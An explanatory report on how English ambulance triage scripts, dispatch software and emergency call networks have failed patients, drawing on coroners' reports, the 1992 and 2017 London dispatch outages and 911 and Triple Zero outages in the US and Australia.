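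The systems also use different thresholds for dangerous breathing. NHS England (2026) explained both methods to the coroner who investigated the death of Adam Ankers in February 2024. An MPDS call-taker times the gap between an unconscious patient's breaths. A gap under four seconds counts as normal and one of four to eight seconds as slow. Anything longer counts as agonal breathing, the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest, and the call-taker starts CPR instructions. In Pathways, breathing is inadequate if the patient takes less than one breath every ten seconds. Breathing once every nine seconds would therefore count as agonal in MPDS but adequate in Pathways, although Pathways call-takers learn to treat any doubt about normal breathing as a cardiac arrest.

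Coroners asked for a breathing test in Pathways after deaths in 2014 and 2015. Lovell's *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* reports that NHS Digital rejected the request because a test might delay CPR advice. The ten-second measure was introduced in 2020, so either the objection was weaker than it first seemed or the later test was quicker.

Ankers's call went through the MPDS protocol for fits, but a cardiac arrest can begin with movements that look like a fit. In December 2023 the Resuscitation Council UK published guidance on collapses during sport. Since January 2025, call-takers using Pathways have had to presume a cardiac arrest in anyone who collapses unconscious during exercise, even if the person is fitting or seems to be breathing regularly. In July 2026 Priority Dispatch was still reviewing its advice on using defibrillator pads in such cases. Each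 ambulance service chooses its own software, so callers in neighbouring counties can get different instructions for the same collapse.

### A phrase the caller did not understand

Roman Barr, 22, had an asthma attack in December 2023. His family rang the ambulance service three times. Call-takers placed him in Category 2 and twice said that no ambulance would be free for several hours, so his family drove him to hospital. His heart stopped on the way, and his mother gave him CPR from the passenger footwell. The car crashed as they reached the hospital, seriously injuring her, and Roman died soon afterwards.

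Lee (2026) found in *Roman Barr* that Roman's lips were already bluish at the time of the first call, but that the triage did not reveal this. The script asked whether the patient was "a deathly colour", a phrase his father did not understand. His father explained that Roman, who was of mixed ethnicity, had a darker skin tone, but the call-taker never asked whether his lips were blue or grey. Lee concluded that clearer wording would probably have put Roman in Category 1, for which an ambulance would have come within about ten minutes even on that busy day. She also found that an earlier ambulance would probably have prevented his death. A review after the death recommended new wording, but the people responsible for Pathways rejected it.

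NHS England (2026) replied on April 20, within the deadline. The phrase dates from before 2005 and is meant to detect shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. NHS England had revised the question for darker skin tones in November 2020 and added training on skin colour in September 2021, so both measures were in place when the call-taker spoke to Roman's father. Much of this help is guidance on the call-taker's screen, which benefits a caller only if the call-taker turns it into a plainer question.

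Before June 2025, the software put a patient with asthma and severe breathing difficulty in Category 1 only if the patient also had an altered mental state and appeared to be in shock. The Care Quality Commission (2026), the health regulator, confirmed that the software now needs only one of these signs. West Midlands Ambulance Service told the regulator that it had asked for Category 1 when a patient with acute asthma was fighting for breath and confused, agitated or drowsy, which the new rule allows.

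If Lee is right that a "yes" to the colour question would have put Roman in Category 1, Roman must already have met the other condition. Under the present rule, he would then have reached Category 1 however his father understood the phrase "a deathly colour". NHS England has therefore probably fixed the rule for patients like Roman while leaving the question unchanged. An asthmatic patient who is alert and whose colour is the only other warning sign still depends on the caller understanding that phrase.

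Another way to fix a hard question is to simplify it. In its reply about Adam Ankers, South Central Ambulance Service (2026) described a decision to ask callers only whether breathing sounds normal or abnormal, because both callers and call-takers struggle to identify particular breathing patterns. More people can answer the simpler question correctly, but it will presumably also flag more patients whose breathing is unusual but harmless, and so increase over-triage.

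### Sound scripts, badly used

Oscar Keenan was 30 days old when his family rang 111 at 05:31 in June 2024 because he was having trouble breathing. The triage outcome was a call from a GP within the hour. The GP rang in time and told the parents to take him straight to hospital, where he died of sepsis the same day. Leach (2025), in *Oscar Keenan*, blamed the software, which she considered ineffective at assessing a deteriorating newborn.

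An auditor at South Central Ambulance Service, which took the call, listened to it two days after Oscar's death. The auditor decided that the call-taker should have used the on-screen guidance to ask more about his breathing, then asked a clinician if the answers stayed unclear. The auditor also found that, from what the parents said, the call should have ended in Category 2. The service told Leach that the court had not asked it for evidence, so she probably had not heard this account when she blamed the algorithm. NHS England (2025) agreed that the call-taker should have brought in a clinician, partly because Oscar's breathing was audible on the line. It concluded that the algorithm had worked as intended and made no changes.

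On this evidence, the call-taker misapplied the script. But NHS England's defence also shows how much Pathways relies on questions outside the script. Call-takers are trained to "probe", or follow up unclear answers, so people without clinical qualifications must recognise when an answer is inadequate, sometimes by judging a baby's breathing over the phone. If most trained call-takers would have missed the same signs, it makes little sense to blame the one who took the call. A service could test this by playing the recording to a sample of its staff and counting how many reach Category 2. South Central instead looked for similar errors elsewhere in its call centres and found no recurring problem, which gives some support to its view.

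The same difficulty arose before Hannah Royle's death in 2020. She was 16, had a severe learning disability and could not speak, so her parents had to describe her illness without her being able to tell them her symptoms. After her father's call, 111 promised that a primary care doctor would make contact within 12 hours. Almost three hours later, her mother rang to say that Hannah could not keep fluids down and that her abdomen was "tight as a drum". The call-taker followed the questions for abdominal pain and got three "not sure" answers. He consulted a clinical adviser, who told him to ask more questions, and he then asked Hannah's mother to take her to hospital. Hannah had a twisted stomach. Her heart stopped on the way, and she died of the resulting brain injury.

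In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* (October 2021), Henderson recorded a death from natural causes to which neglect contributed. She found that both call-takers had departed significantly from the rules and should have recognised a complex case. She also criticised the script for making no allowance for disability and called the clinical adviser's skills wholly inadequate. NHS Digital agreed that both calls should have gone to a clinician. It reviewed the abdominal pain questions with two medical royal colleges and left them unchanged, but introduced training on learning disabilities in September 2021.

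NHS Digital's argument was reasonable, because better questions about pain would not have helped much with a patient who could not describe any pain. The usual remedy, passing the call to someone with clinical training, also failed here, because the clinician whom the second call-taker consulted told him to go back to the script.

### Facts that the software has no use for

Some of the coroners' criticisms concern information that callers volunteered but that could not affect the result. The law firm Browne Jacobson reviewed coroners' reports and found criticism of MPDS for ignoring blood-thinning medication when a head injury keeps bleeding. Bone reported in *Coroner raises concerns about ambulance triage of drug overdose* (October 2026) that a Northamptonshire coroner believed the software should take account of how much of a drug a patient has taken, as well as which drug.

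Miles Robinson had chest pain, was vomiting and believed he was having a heart attack when his granddaughter rang 999 at 03:37 on December 19, 2022. London Ambulance Service later accepted that it had wrongly triaged the call as Category 3 instead of Category 2. He was told how long he would have to wait and took an Uber to an urgent treatment centre instead. His heart stopped when he arrived, and he died about two hours later.

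Reeves (2025), in *Miles Robinson*, also raised a concern that did not depend on the call-taker's mistake. The MPDS chest pain protocol has no code specific to a heart attack and cannot take account of a patient's belief that he is having one. It also cannot place a conscious, breathing patient above Category 2. Reeves feared that a patient who was alone could go into cardiac arrest after hanging up and be unable to ring again. According to 3PB's *Jeremy Warner represents family at the inquest into Miles Robinson's death* (2025), published by the family's barrister's chambers, she concluded after hearing from a cardiologist that the delays did not cause Robinson's death.

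NHS England (2024) states that Pathways also gives Category 2 for active chest pain, so the Category 2 ceiling is not unique to MPDS. Changing the category would be a national decision, and Reeves sent her report to both the ambulance service and the advisory group that assigns categories, with replies due by September 2, 2025. A patient's fear of a heart attack should count if it predicts one better than the symptoms alone, but Reeves's report contains no evidence on whether it does.

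The questions call-takers asked about Robert Fray did not account for the number of calls made for him. Staff at a dialysis centre first rang 999 at 18:03 on April 4, 2022, because he had signs of sepsis. The second call raised him from Category 3 to Category 2, and later calls did not change his category. Bennett argued in *Robert Fray* (2024) that repeated calls over several hours can themselves be a sign that a patient is getting worse. The call-taker asked each time whether the patient's condition had changed, which only helps if the caller knows what it was before.

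The software also failed to connect the calls because it looked for duplicates by location, within 250 metres, and not by name. When Fray went home and a neighbour rang for him, the service opened a new case, and the first crew drove to a dialysis centre that had closed. West Midlands Ambulance Service (2024) put the extra delay at 14 minutes. It pointed out that most repeat callers only want to know when the ambulance will come, and that the neighbour's call was fully triaged and again rated Category 2. Linking the calls would therefore have brought help slightly sooner, but would not in itself have raised his priority.

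The service still accepted both criticisms. It promised a clinical review after three or more repeat calls and asked its CAD supplier to match patients by name, date of birth, NHS number and phone number, though it had no delivery date for that change. The larger failure came later, when Fray spent more than 15 hours in a hospital waiting area. Bennett found that prompt treatment on arrival would have prevented his death.

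NHS England has a good argument against adding a question after each such case. Muluembet Yohanes died in February 2025 after recent brain surgery. London Ambulance Service wanted the guidance for the head injury and vomiting questions to mention neurosurgery. NHS England (2026) refused in August because Pathways follows symptoms and cannot cover every possible operation. Adding a five-second question to each of the 2.5 million assessments that Pathways supports each month would take almost 3,500 hours and delay the questions after it. The vomiting script does ask about surgery in the past seven days, but some calls reach an outcome before that question comes up. NHS England agreed to review its training on patients whose hospital has given them specific instructions for when they get worse.

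### How far the defence of scripts goes

In his reply on the Barr case, the health minister defended scripts for their consistency (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). Standard questions make a caller's treatment depend less on who picks up the phone. They also make errors easier to correct. The 2025 asthma change applied to every service that uses Pathways, whereas a lesson from one call-taker's bad judgment has to reach thousands of colleagues through training.

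The number of errors also needs to be judged against the volume of calls. Wessex LMCs' *An average day in NHS England* (2026) gives daily averages of 27,328 calls to 999 and 54,394 to 111 in the year to March 2026, or almost 30 million a year in total. Lovell reported 11 deaths since 2015 in which coroners had raised concerns about Pathways, which was then handling more than 16.5 million calls a year. NHS England described such incidents as extremely rare.

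Coroners also see a selective sample. Nobody holds an inquest for a patient whom a scripted question saved, or for one whom an unscripted call-taker would have missed. Each coroner sees one patient who needed a faster response and asks for a faster response for similar patients. NHS England, unlike the coroners, has to consider the combined effect of all their recommendations. If it accepted every such request, Category 1 would fill up with people who did not need it.

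However, the same selection leaves out patients who survived with brain damage and deaths that nobody traced back to a phone call. Eleven deaths is therefore a minimum, and dividing it by the number of calls does not give an error rate. Even rare faults matter with this many calls, because a fault that affected one assessment in 100,000 would affect 25 people a month.

Ambulance shortages contributed to several of the deaths, and in at least one the script worked as intended. In late 2024 a woman rang 999 because her partner, who had a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe), was struggling to breathe. The reviewer in the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *Request for Secondary Case Review* (2026) found the call-taker compliant and the Delta-level code correct. The Academies recommend an immediate response with lights and sirens for that code, but the call-taker told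 her that help would take about an hour. The reviewer thought the delay had probably contributed to the outcome.

When Fray's first call came in, 629 emergency calls in the West Midlands were waiting for an ambulance. The service lost 1,756 hours that day to queues for handing patients over at hospitals, equivalent to a quarter of its staff on duty. The same kind of delay left no crew free for Roman Barr. In April 2026 the minister said the average handover in the West Midlands took 54 and a half minutes, against a national maximum of 45.

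Shortages do not excuse a wrong category, though, because the fewer ambulances there are, the more a patient's life depends on the right one. When ambulances are plentiful, a patient wrongly placed in Category 2 instead of Category 1 may wait a few minutes longer. On the day Barr died, the difference was between a wait of about ten minutes and one of several hours.

They also weaken the main safeguard in Pathways, passing doubtful calls to a clinician. Oliver Shelley's family feared meningitis when they rang for him in July 2024. The call-taker looked for a meningitis pathway, which does not exist because Pathways is organised by symptom, and asked a senior colleague who was not a clinician. The call-taker could not settle on a main symptom and placed Oliver in the queue for a clinician. NHS England (2026) told the coroner that questions to detect meningitis and the sepsis it can cause appear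 in more than 100 pathways. Choosing any one of rash, vomiting, headache or behaviour change as the main symptom would have led to a Category 2 ambulance.

Call-takers are trained to pass a call with no clear main symptom to a clinician, but this assumes that one is available at once. NHS England wrote that Pathways cannot allow for local delays, because they vary. South East Coast Ambulance Service has since told staff to involve clinicians earlier when symptoms are multiple or unclear, and has introduced software that picks out the patients at highest risk in the clinicians' queue.

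## Choosing and routing the ambulance automatically

A patient in the right category can still wait too long if the service sends the wrong ambulance. CAD ranks vehicles by location, availability, crew skills and expected arrival time. Any of this information may be out of date when the software uses it. Even with perfect data, someone has to decide how much to favour the current caller over later callers.

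### How CAD ranks vehicles

CAD gets a vehicle's location from satellite tracking, but in London it relied on crews to report whether they were free. *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* (Drake, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) describes how crews used a terminal in the cab to log when they were responding, on scene, taking a patient to hospital or available again. CAD then recommended the quickest of the nearest available vehicles to a human allocator, who made the decision.

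The ambulance that can arrive first is not always the most suitable. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) gives the example of a basic crew ten minutes away and an advanced crew twenty minutes away. The basic crew is the better choice for a cardiac arrest, where speed matters more than advanced skills, but the advanced crew may be better for a patient who needs drugs or intravenous treatment.

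Travel times are also uncertain. When Drake and colleagues studied London, its CAD relied on fixed estimates for each route or on past speeds. One interviewee asked why a phone could show congested roads in red when CAD could not.

Live traffic forecasts help, but relying on them can still mean sending the slower ambulance. In *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026) worked with Hong Kong's fire service, which runs the city's ambulances. They simulated trips from two depots to 50 places on Hong Kong Island. Assigning each place a fixed depot gave the faster choice in only about 56% of runs, although the researchers had picked places where either depot could plausibly be faster.

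In one simulated incident, the forecast travel time was 712 seconds from the first depot and 802 from the second. A dispatcher following the forecast would have chosen the first depot, but that trip took 932 seconds, compared with 792 from the second. The simulator produced these "actual" times by requesting a new Google forecast after each stretch of road, so the experiment is better evidence of how much forecasts change during a trip than of how long a real ambulance with sirens would take.

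The ambulance can also be sent to the wrong place. CAD finds addresses in a gazetteer, a database of places and their coordinates. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) records that control room staff found their gazetteer mostly reliable, despite known inadequacies. Even a correct address doesn't help if the patient has left, as when the first crew sent to Robert Fray drove to a closed dialysis centre.

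### The nearest ambulance and the next caller

The simplest rule is to send the closest available ambulance. This serves the current caller as well as possible but doesn't account for the area the ambulance leaves. Other rules also protect cover, the service's ability to reach whoever calls next.

Suppose ambulance A is 4 minutes from a caller and ambulance B is 6 minutes away. Before whichever one is sent becomes free again, there is a 50% chance of a second call from a zone that A can reach in 5 minutes and B in 15.

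| | Present caller's wait | Second caller's wait, if there is one | Expected total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send A | 4 min | 15 min | 4 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 min |
| Send B | 6 min | 5 min | 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 min |

Sending B saves an average of three minutes in total. If the chance of a second call is p, the average total is 4 + 15p minutes when A is sent and 6 + 5p minutes when B is sent, so B is the better choice whenever p is above 20%.

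This arithmetic counts every minute equally. If the present caller's minutes matter more than 2.5 times as much as the next caller's, A is the better choice even at a 50% chance. A cardiac arrest could easily justify that weight. Lin and colleagues cite a model in which survival falls from about 49% with immediate resuscitation to about 22% after a four-minute delay.

Some rules make an exception for the most urgent calls. One that Guigues and colleagues describe, by Andersson and Värbrand, always sends the closest ambulance to them. For other calls, it gives each zone a preparedness score:

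preparedness = (1 / demand) × the sum of (weight / travel time) over the available ambulances

The weight is larger for ambulances closer to the zone. Among the ambulances that can reach the caller within a set time, the rule picks the one whose departure keeps the score of the worst-covered zone as high as possible. In the invented example, with demand and weights all set to 1, sending A leaves the second zone with a score of 1/15 (0.07), while sending B leaves it with 1/5 (0.20). The rule therefore sends B, provided the call is not one of the most urgent.

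Guigues and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that a rule that protects cover for future calls sometimes performs worse than sending the closest ambulance. They also describe a policy by Jagtenberg and colleagues that greatly reduced the share of late arrivals in simulation but made the average response much slower. Both effects can occur together because a rule that counts only late arrivals ignores differences among those that meet the deadline. If the deadline is eight minutes, the rule treats arrivals at one minute and seven minutes as equally good, so it does not favor the faster ambulance.

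*Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a 2017 study by Jagtenberg and colleagues that reported an 18% reduction in the share of late arrivals. A manager judged on late arrivals would welcome that figure, but it does not show that patients as a group got help sooner. The same paper cites work by McLay and Mayorga on choosing vehicles when the triage category may be wrong. Their rule covered truly high-risk patients better than sending the closest unit did. Triage errors matter here because, when a rule reserves the closest ambulance for the most urgent calls, a patient whose urgency is underrated also has to wait for an ambulance from farther away.

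### Who authorises the trade

In the example, the caller waits two more minutes, without being asked to agree, for the sake of someone who is not yet ill and may never call. Dispatchers have long made similar choices when they hold back the last ambulance in a district, and a manager can ask them to justify it. When software makes the choice, the justification depends on numbers that someone set before the call.

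Guigues and colleagues show how much depends on those numbers. They compared their own policy with nine others in simulations based on emergency calls in Rio de Janeiro from January 2016 to February 2018. One parameter in their policy sets how much weight future callers get relative to the present one. In their tests, a minute's delay to a high-priority patient counted four times as much as a minute's delay to a low-priority one. Sending a basic crew when an advanced one was preferable carried a penalty of 6,000 time units. The unit is presumably a second, which would make the penalty equal to a 25-minute delay for a high-priority patient.

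The researchers offer their results only as examples, because accurate models of how delay affects patients do not exist for most emergencies. A service that adopted such a policy would have to choose its own values. That choice is partly clinical and partly about fairness between districts, and if the service kept the supplier's default setting, nobody in authority would have considered either question. The service's board could approve and publish the values, so that a patient's family would at least have someone to question.

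Official targets also indirectly authorise some of these trades. Before England reformed its response standards in 2017, pressure to meet time targets led services to send vehicles too early and to send several to one incident. Drake and colleagues describe a 2017 London pilot that kept ambulances inside the North Central sector because response times for high-priority incidents there had been persistently poor. This protects cover in one sector, but a patient just across the boundary may have to wait for an ambulance from farther away. London also had an "Active Area Cover" desk, where staff balanced vehicles between sectors. In both cases managers or control room staff made the trade, so someone could be asked about it.

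The Rio policy had the lowest overall cost in most of the simulations and was among the fastest on average. It did worse when there were few ambulances, because its calculation assumes that each station mostly serves its own area. This is a serious limitation, since ambulance shortages contributed to several of the deaths that coroners have examined. The researchers say the main problem in such a setting is a lack of resources, not the dispatch policy.

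### Learned rules, so far in simulation

Lin and colleagues apply machine learning to a narrower decision: whether to send a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest in case the first gets stuck in traffic. Their system, IDEAL, works in three steps:

1. It learns travel times for individual roads from past ambulance trips, even though the records do not show which route each crew took. It then builds a set of plausible traffic scenarios for the time of the call, in which roads with similar characteristics slow down together.
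2. It looks for the scenario in which another route, from either depot, would beat the first ambulance's route by the most.
3. It recommends a second ambulance if that gap exceeds a threshold in seconds.

The gap is the largest difference, across all scenarios, between the travel time on the first route and the travel time on the fastest route. The system accounts for slowdowns that affect many roads at once, so it can avoid sending a second ambulance into the same congestion as the first.

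Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as in the invented example, because a low threshold helps more cardiac arrest patients but takes more ambulances away from everyone else. With a similar number of dispatches, IDEAL got an ambulance to the patient faster than fixed territories or Google's forecasts did, and also reduced the risk of very long delays.

These results come from replaying past cardiac arrests in a simulator, and the Rio results are also simulated. Neither study shows what happens when crews take a different road, dispatchers reject a recommendation or a vehicle's recorded status is wrong. In live use, Hong Kong already sends the ambulance with the shortest predicted travel time, a much simpler method than the one the researchers propose. The Hong Kong study is closer to practice than most simulations because the fire service supplied ten years of records and a senior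 ambulance officer advised on procedures.

### London, October and November 1992

All these rules depend on knowing where the ambulances are and which are free. The London Ambulance Service had problems in 1992 when its software did not have that information.

Under the old paper system, call-takers wrote each incident on a form and put it on a conveyor belt. An allocator for one of three divisions then chose a vehicle, using notes on each vehicle's location and activity. The method was slow, and staff relied on memory to spot duplicate calls. Managers wanted to replace it with a system that would automatically propose an ambulance for most calls, which no other British emergency service had attempted. A call-taker could accept the proposal if the vehicle was within 11 minutes of the incident. Otherwise, an allocator would choose.

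The service gave a small software company, Systems Options, until January 8, 1992 to deliver the system. Most of the prospective suppliers had questioned the deadline, but the service had told them it was not negotiable. When the date passed, managers introduced the system in pieces over the following months, while staff kept paper records and could correct the software's mistakes. Because of an error in a formula, the system failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and other bugs sometimes kept it from finding the nearest one. Once, an incident was lost because someone had switched off a printer, and no ambulance went.

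At 07:00 on October 26, the service removed the paper backup and began relying on the software's proposals across all of London. It also rearranged the control room, separated allocators from the radio operators they had worked beside, and told staff to minimize voice contact with crews. The software still had 81 unresolved faults, two of which the service classed as causing severe degradation.

Few calls came in at first, and staff coped. As the day got busier, according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority, a chain of problems developed:

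1. CAD's record of the fleet went out of date. Radio black spots and congested channels blocked messages, crews missed status buttons under pressure, and some took a different vehicle from the one assigned.
2. Working from wrong locations and statuses, the software sent several vehicles to the same incident or passed over the closest one. It also had fewer vehicles left to assign.
3. When a vehicle's status did not change in the expected order, the software put the incident back on the waiting list, even if it had already assigned an ambulance. It also produced exception messages, which asked staff to sort out discrepancies. Unanswered messages generated more messages, and older ones scrolled off the screen.
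4. The growing lists slowed the system. Assignments took longer still because the software needed more time to assess distant vehicles, and allocators had to check that each vehicle was really free.
5. People rang again to ask where their ambulance was. The software did not recognise all the duplicates, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes.
6. Crews became frustrated by the delays and by the public's reaction. This may have made them more likely to press buttons in the wrong order or take another vehicle, which would have made CAD's records worse.

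At one point staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed the system up, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

The inquiry concluded that the computer system had largely done what its designers intended on those two days and had not failed in a technical sense, but the design needed near-perfect information. Staff still had some formal power to correct the software's choices, but without paper records or easy radio contact they often could not tell which ones were wrong.

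Unusual demand did not explain the collapse. On each of the two days, the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for October. After adjusting for repeat calls, the inquiry put the number of calls at only 6% above average. The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, had told Parliament that there had been too many calls, but in February she told it that this was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993). The service's managers had blamed deliberate misuse by ambulance crews. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this, and thought that any misuse would have been only one of many causes.

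On the afternoon of October 27, the control room returned to a partly manual method. Call-takers entered calls on the computer and printed the details, and staff then contacted the station nearest the incident to find a vehicle. This worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after 2 a.m. on November 4, the system slowed and then locked up because the server had run out of memory. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little memory each time an ambulance was sent and never released it. Restarting the workstations did not help, and the backup server did not take over because Systems Options had set it up only for the original design, which did not include printers.

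Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then went back to paper. The crash caused little disruption because it happened at a quiet hour and everyone could see that the system had stopped. In October the software had kept running and issuing bad assignments, which did far more damage.

### How many people died in 1992

Press reports blamed the October breakdown for 20 deaths, and some put the number as high as 30. The National Union of Public Employees said that introducing an untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry could not confirm these claims. It reported that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. It recommended that media outlets that had reported such deaths make this clear.

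The figure of 26 covers more than a year, most of it before the system went fully live, so it is not a count of deaths linked to the two days in October. The inquiry finished less than four months after the breakdown, when some inquests may not have taken place. Even where a coroner could not show that a faster ambulance would have saved a patient, the delay may still have done harm. The sources establish that there were severe delays, but not that the delays caused any specific death. They do not rule such deaths out, but the numbers reported in the press had no established basis.

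The chief executive, John Wilby, resigned after the failure, and the board's chairman announced he would step down when the inquiry reported. Others shared responsibility. The project team had not told the board about references that cast doubt on whether Systems Options could deliver on time. The regional health authority had repeatedly raised concerns, then accepted the chief executive's assurances without commissioning an independent technical review. In the parliamentary debate, the opposition's health spokesman quoted the authority's general manager as saying of the arrangement, "I sense that no one is in charge".

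### New Year's Day 2017

London's CAD failed again at 00:30 on January 1, 2017, the busiest night of the year. As in the memory fault of November 1992, an old change had slowly used up the system's resources. According to London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), a software upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the database's "Recycle Bin" from emptying properly. Under heavy use, the process that managed the bin took all the available computing capacity.

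Staff switched to paper forms and asked the triage questions from a card index. On an ordinary night the service gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 2,500. Staff could not keep up on paper, and neighbouring services were too busy to help much. The service began redirecting calls automatically, and other agencies answered and triaged 494 of them.

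The software was available again within 90 minutes. Staff then had to enter the paper records into CAD while new calls kept arriving, and operations took another four hours to return fully to normal.

One patient's treatment may have been delayed as a result. The service's report does not name him, but Cooper (2017), in *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*, reported on the inquest into the death of Victor Bede, 53, who had fallen and hit his head in Bayswater. Someone rang 999 for him at 2:18 and gave up after nine minutes without getting through. An operator rang back, and a call-taker gave Bede the second-highest priority, for which the target was then to respond to 75% of calls within eight minutes.

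No ambulance was free to go immediately. The call-taker stayed on the line and raised the priority when Bede stopped breathing. An ambulance arrived 12 minutes after that, which is the figure given in the service's report, but it leaves out most of the delay. The wait from the first 999 call was almost 50 minutes. The service's head of quality assurance told the inquest that the wait was unacceptable, and that the computer failure and the number of calls had both contributed.

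The coroner found that Bede died of methamphetamine poisoning, from about seven times a recreational dose. She had heard no evidence that an earlier ambulance would have saved him, so although the outage contributed to a long delay, nobody has shown that it caused his death. The timing suggests that the recovery from the outage was also dangerous. If the service's account is right, staff were still working on paper when the first call was made, about a quarter of an hour after the software became available again.

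Four reviews followed, covering harm to patients, the IT system, the service's contingency plans and earlier outages. The review of patient harm found no other significant effect on patients, and credited the extra clinicians on duty with spotting people who got worse while they waited. PA Consulting reviewed the IT system and found that the service had fewer outages than comparable organisations, but lacked expertise and did not test or maintain CAD regularly. NHS England judged the contingency plans too weak for a failure on the busiest night of the year. The reviews and a separate technical analysis made 55 recommendations, and the service had completed 23 of them by June 2017.

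### How well paper works

London had lost its software many times before the New Year failure. NHS England counted ten unplanned CAD outages between December 2013 and November 2016. In eight of them, nobody reported any effect on the service. In the other two, reported problems included calls waiting in queues and incidents without an ambulance.

In April 2017 the service took CAD down overnight to install overdue updates. The upgrade failed, and staff stayed on paper until 13:30. The service reported no measurable delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. The crash of November 1992 also happened in the early hours, and staff managed on paper then too. Paper seems adequate when calls are few, but services would normally schedule tests at those times, so a successful test is little evidence that paper would work on a busy night such as New Year's Eve.

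Working on paper is difficult partly because it replaces only some of what CAD does. The card index gave call-takers the same triage questions as the software. Nothing replaced the live map, and Cooper reports that staff found it harder to tell where ambulances were. They also had to fax notes between the control rooms in Bow and Waterloo. As a result, vehicle assignment suffered most when few ambulances were available.

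Practice also matters, because people lose skills that software normally makes unnecessary. The service told the inquest that staff often rehearsed with paper. NHS England lists three planned outages for testing in 2014, two in 2015 and none in the first eleven months of 2016, although staff can also practise without switching CAD off. The review of harm to patients recommended regular refresher training for ambulance crews as well as control room staff, since a control room working on paper depends on crews to report where they are. It also recommended putting a unique number on each paper form, so that staff could later match it to the right computer record, and including cancellation times, so that reviewers could work out how long patients had waited.

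## Calls lost in the network without an alarm

When London's dispatch software crashed on New Year's Day 2017, staff could see that it had stopped, and they switched to paper. They could do this because calls were still reaching them. A silent failure is a fault that stops or misdirects calls without alerting the people who could act. During one, the answering centre's screens and radios keep working, and its phones ring less often, which usually means there are fewer emergencies.

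A large outage can be easy to notice. On July 8, 2026, a fault in the network of Telstra, an Australian phone company, disrupted businesses and public transport across the country. It also blocked more than 600 calls to Triple Zero (000), the national emergency number, according to The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week*. Because other services were failing too, callers who could not get through at least had reason to suspect the network.

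### Colorado, April 2014

Late on April 9, 2014, a routing hub in Englewood, Colorado, stopped passing 911 calls to 81 answering centres in seven states. More than 11 million people lost some or all of their 911 service for up to six hours, and over 6,600 calls never arrived. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, investigated the outage. According to its report, *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), apparently nobody died as a result.

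The hub belonged to Intrado, which provided some part of the 911 service for about half of the country's answering centres. In Washington, the worst-affected state, Intrado was a subcontractor to the phone company CenturyLink. About ten switches within the state had once routed its 911 calls. By 2014, the calls went to one of two Intrado hubs, in Colorado or Miami, and then back to Washington. This was cheaper, but a single fault could now affect the whole state.

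Many centres still received calls over an older type of phone line, and the hub had to assign each call to one of these lines. The software gave every assignment a number in a log, and its programmers had set a maximum for those numbers. The failure went as follows, in Pacific time:

1. At 11:54 p.m. the counter reached its maximum, and the software stopped assigning lines. Each new call waited for an assignment until it timed out. Many callers heard a busy signal.
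2. At 12:54 a.m., a full hour later, the first alarms appeared. Intrado had accepted a default setting that ranked them as minor. The system produced thousands of them but grouped them in a summary, and staff did not realise what had failed. Because of the low ranking, the system also did not switch to Miami automatically.
3. At 12:58 a.m., by CenturyLink's account, it told Intrado that answering centres were reporting trouble. Both companies then lost time on a separate 911 outage in Oregon, which they wrongly thought was related.
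4. At about 6 a.m. Intrado's staff found the fault and switched the calls to Miami by hand. Service returned almost immediately.

The Miami hub could have taken the calls all along. Answering centres could themselves divert calls to a neighbouring centre, but in many cases the neighbour depended on the same hub. One county in North Carolina diverted its calls and lost none.

Emergency centres also had trouble getting information about the outage. Some that rang CenturyLink waited on hold for half an hour. CenturyLink sent mass emails at about 3 a.m., but officials in Snohomish County said many had the wrong addresses. In northern California, none of the affected centres noticed the outage. They had lost only the calls from two mobile carriers, and the rest came in as usual over another network. Officials there learned of the outage when the FCC contacted them during its investigation.

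The missing calls reportedly included ones about a heart attack, an overdose and an intruder breaking into a home. In April 2015, CenturyLink agreed to pay $16 million and Intrado $1.4 million, a month after Verizon, which served the Californian centres, settled for $3.4 million. The FCC (2015) said the April amounts reflected how many centres each company served. Intrado, whose software had failed, therefore paid the least. This division makes some sense because it gives the company that holds the contract with the public authorities a strong reason to supervise its subcontractors, and the settlements required closer supervision. But the phone company may know little about the fault. Intrado had argued that confidentiality terms in its contracts stopped it from assembling a complete account of the outage for the answering centres or the FCC.

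### Australia, September 2025

Shortly after midnight on September 18, 2025, eastern Australian time, the equipment maker Nokia began upgrading a firewall at a South Australian exchange owned by Optus, the country's second-largest phone company. Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose the wrong method. Nobody diverted calls before Nokia closed the gateway. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reported that ordinary calls were rerouted but emergency calls were not.

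Over about 14 hours, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. Optus commissioned an independent review from the executive Kerry Schott, who found at least ten mistakes by the two companies. Optus fixed the problem within minutes of understanding it, according to James's *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*.

The first emergency call failed at 12:18 a.m., according to a timeline Optus gave a Senate committee, published in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Within about half an hour, engineers at both companies had noticed failing calls and opened tickets. Optus's automated emails showed more failures than usual but did not identify any as emergency calls. Schott found that staff had "astoundingly" put the early alerts down to the upgrade.

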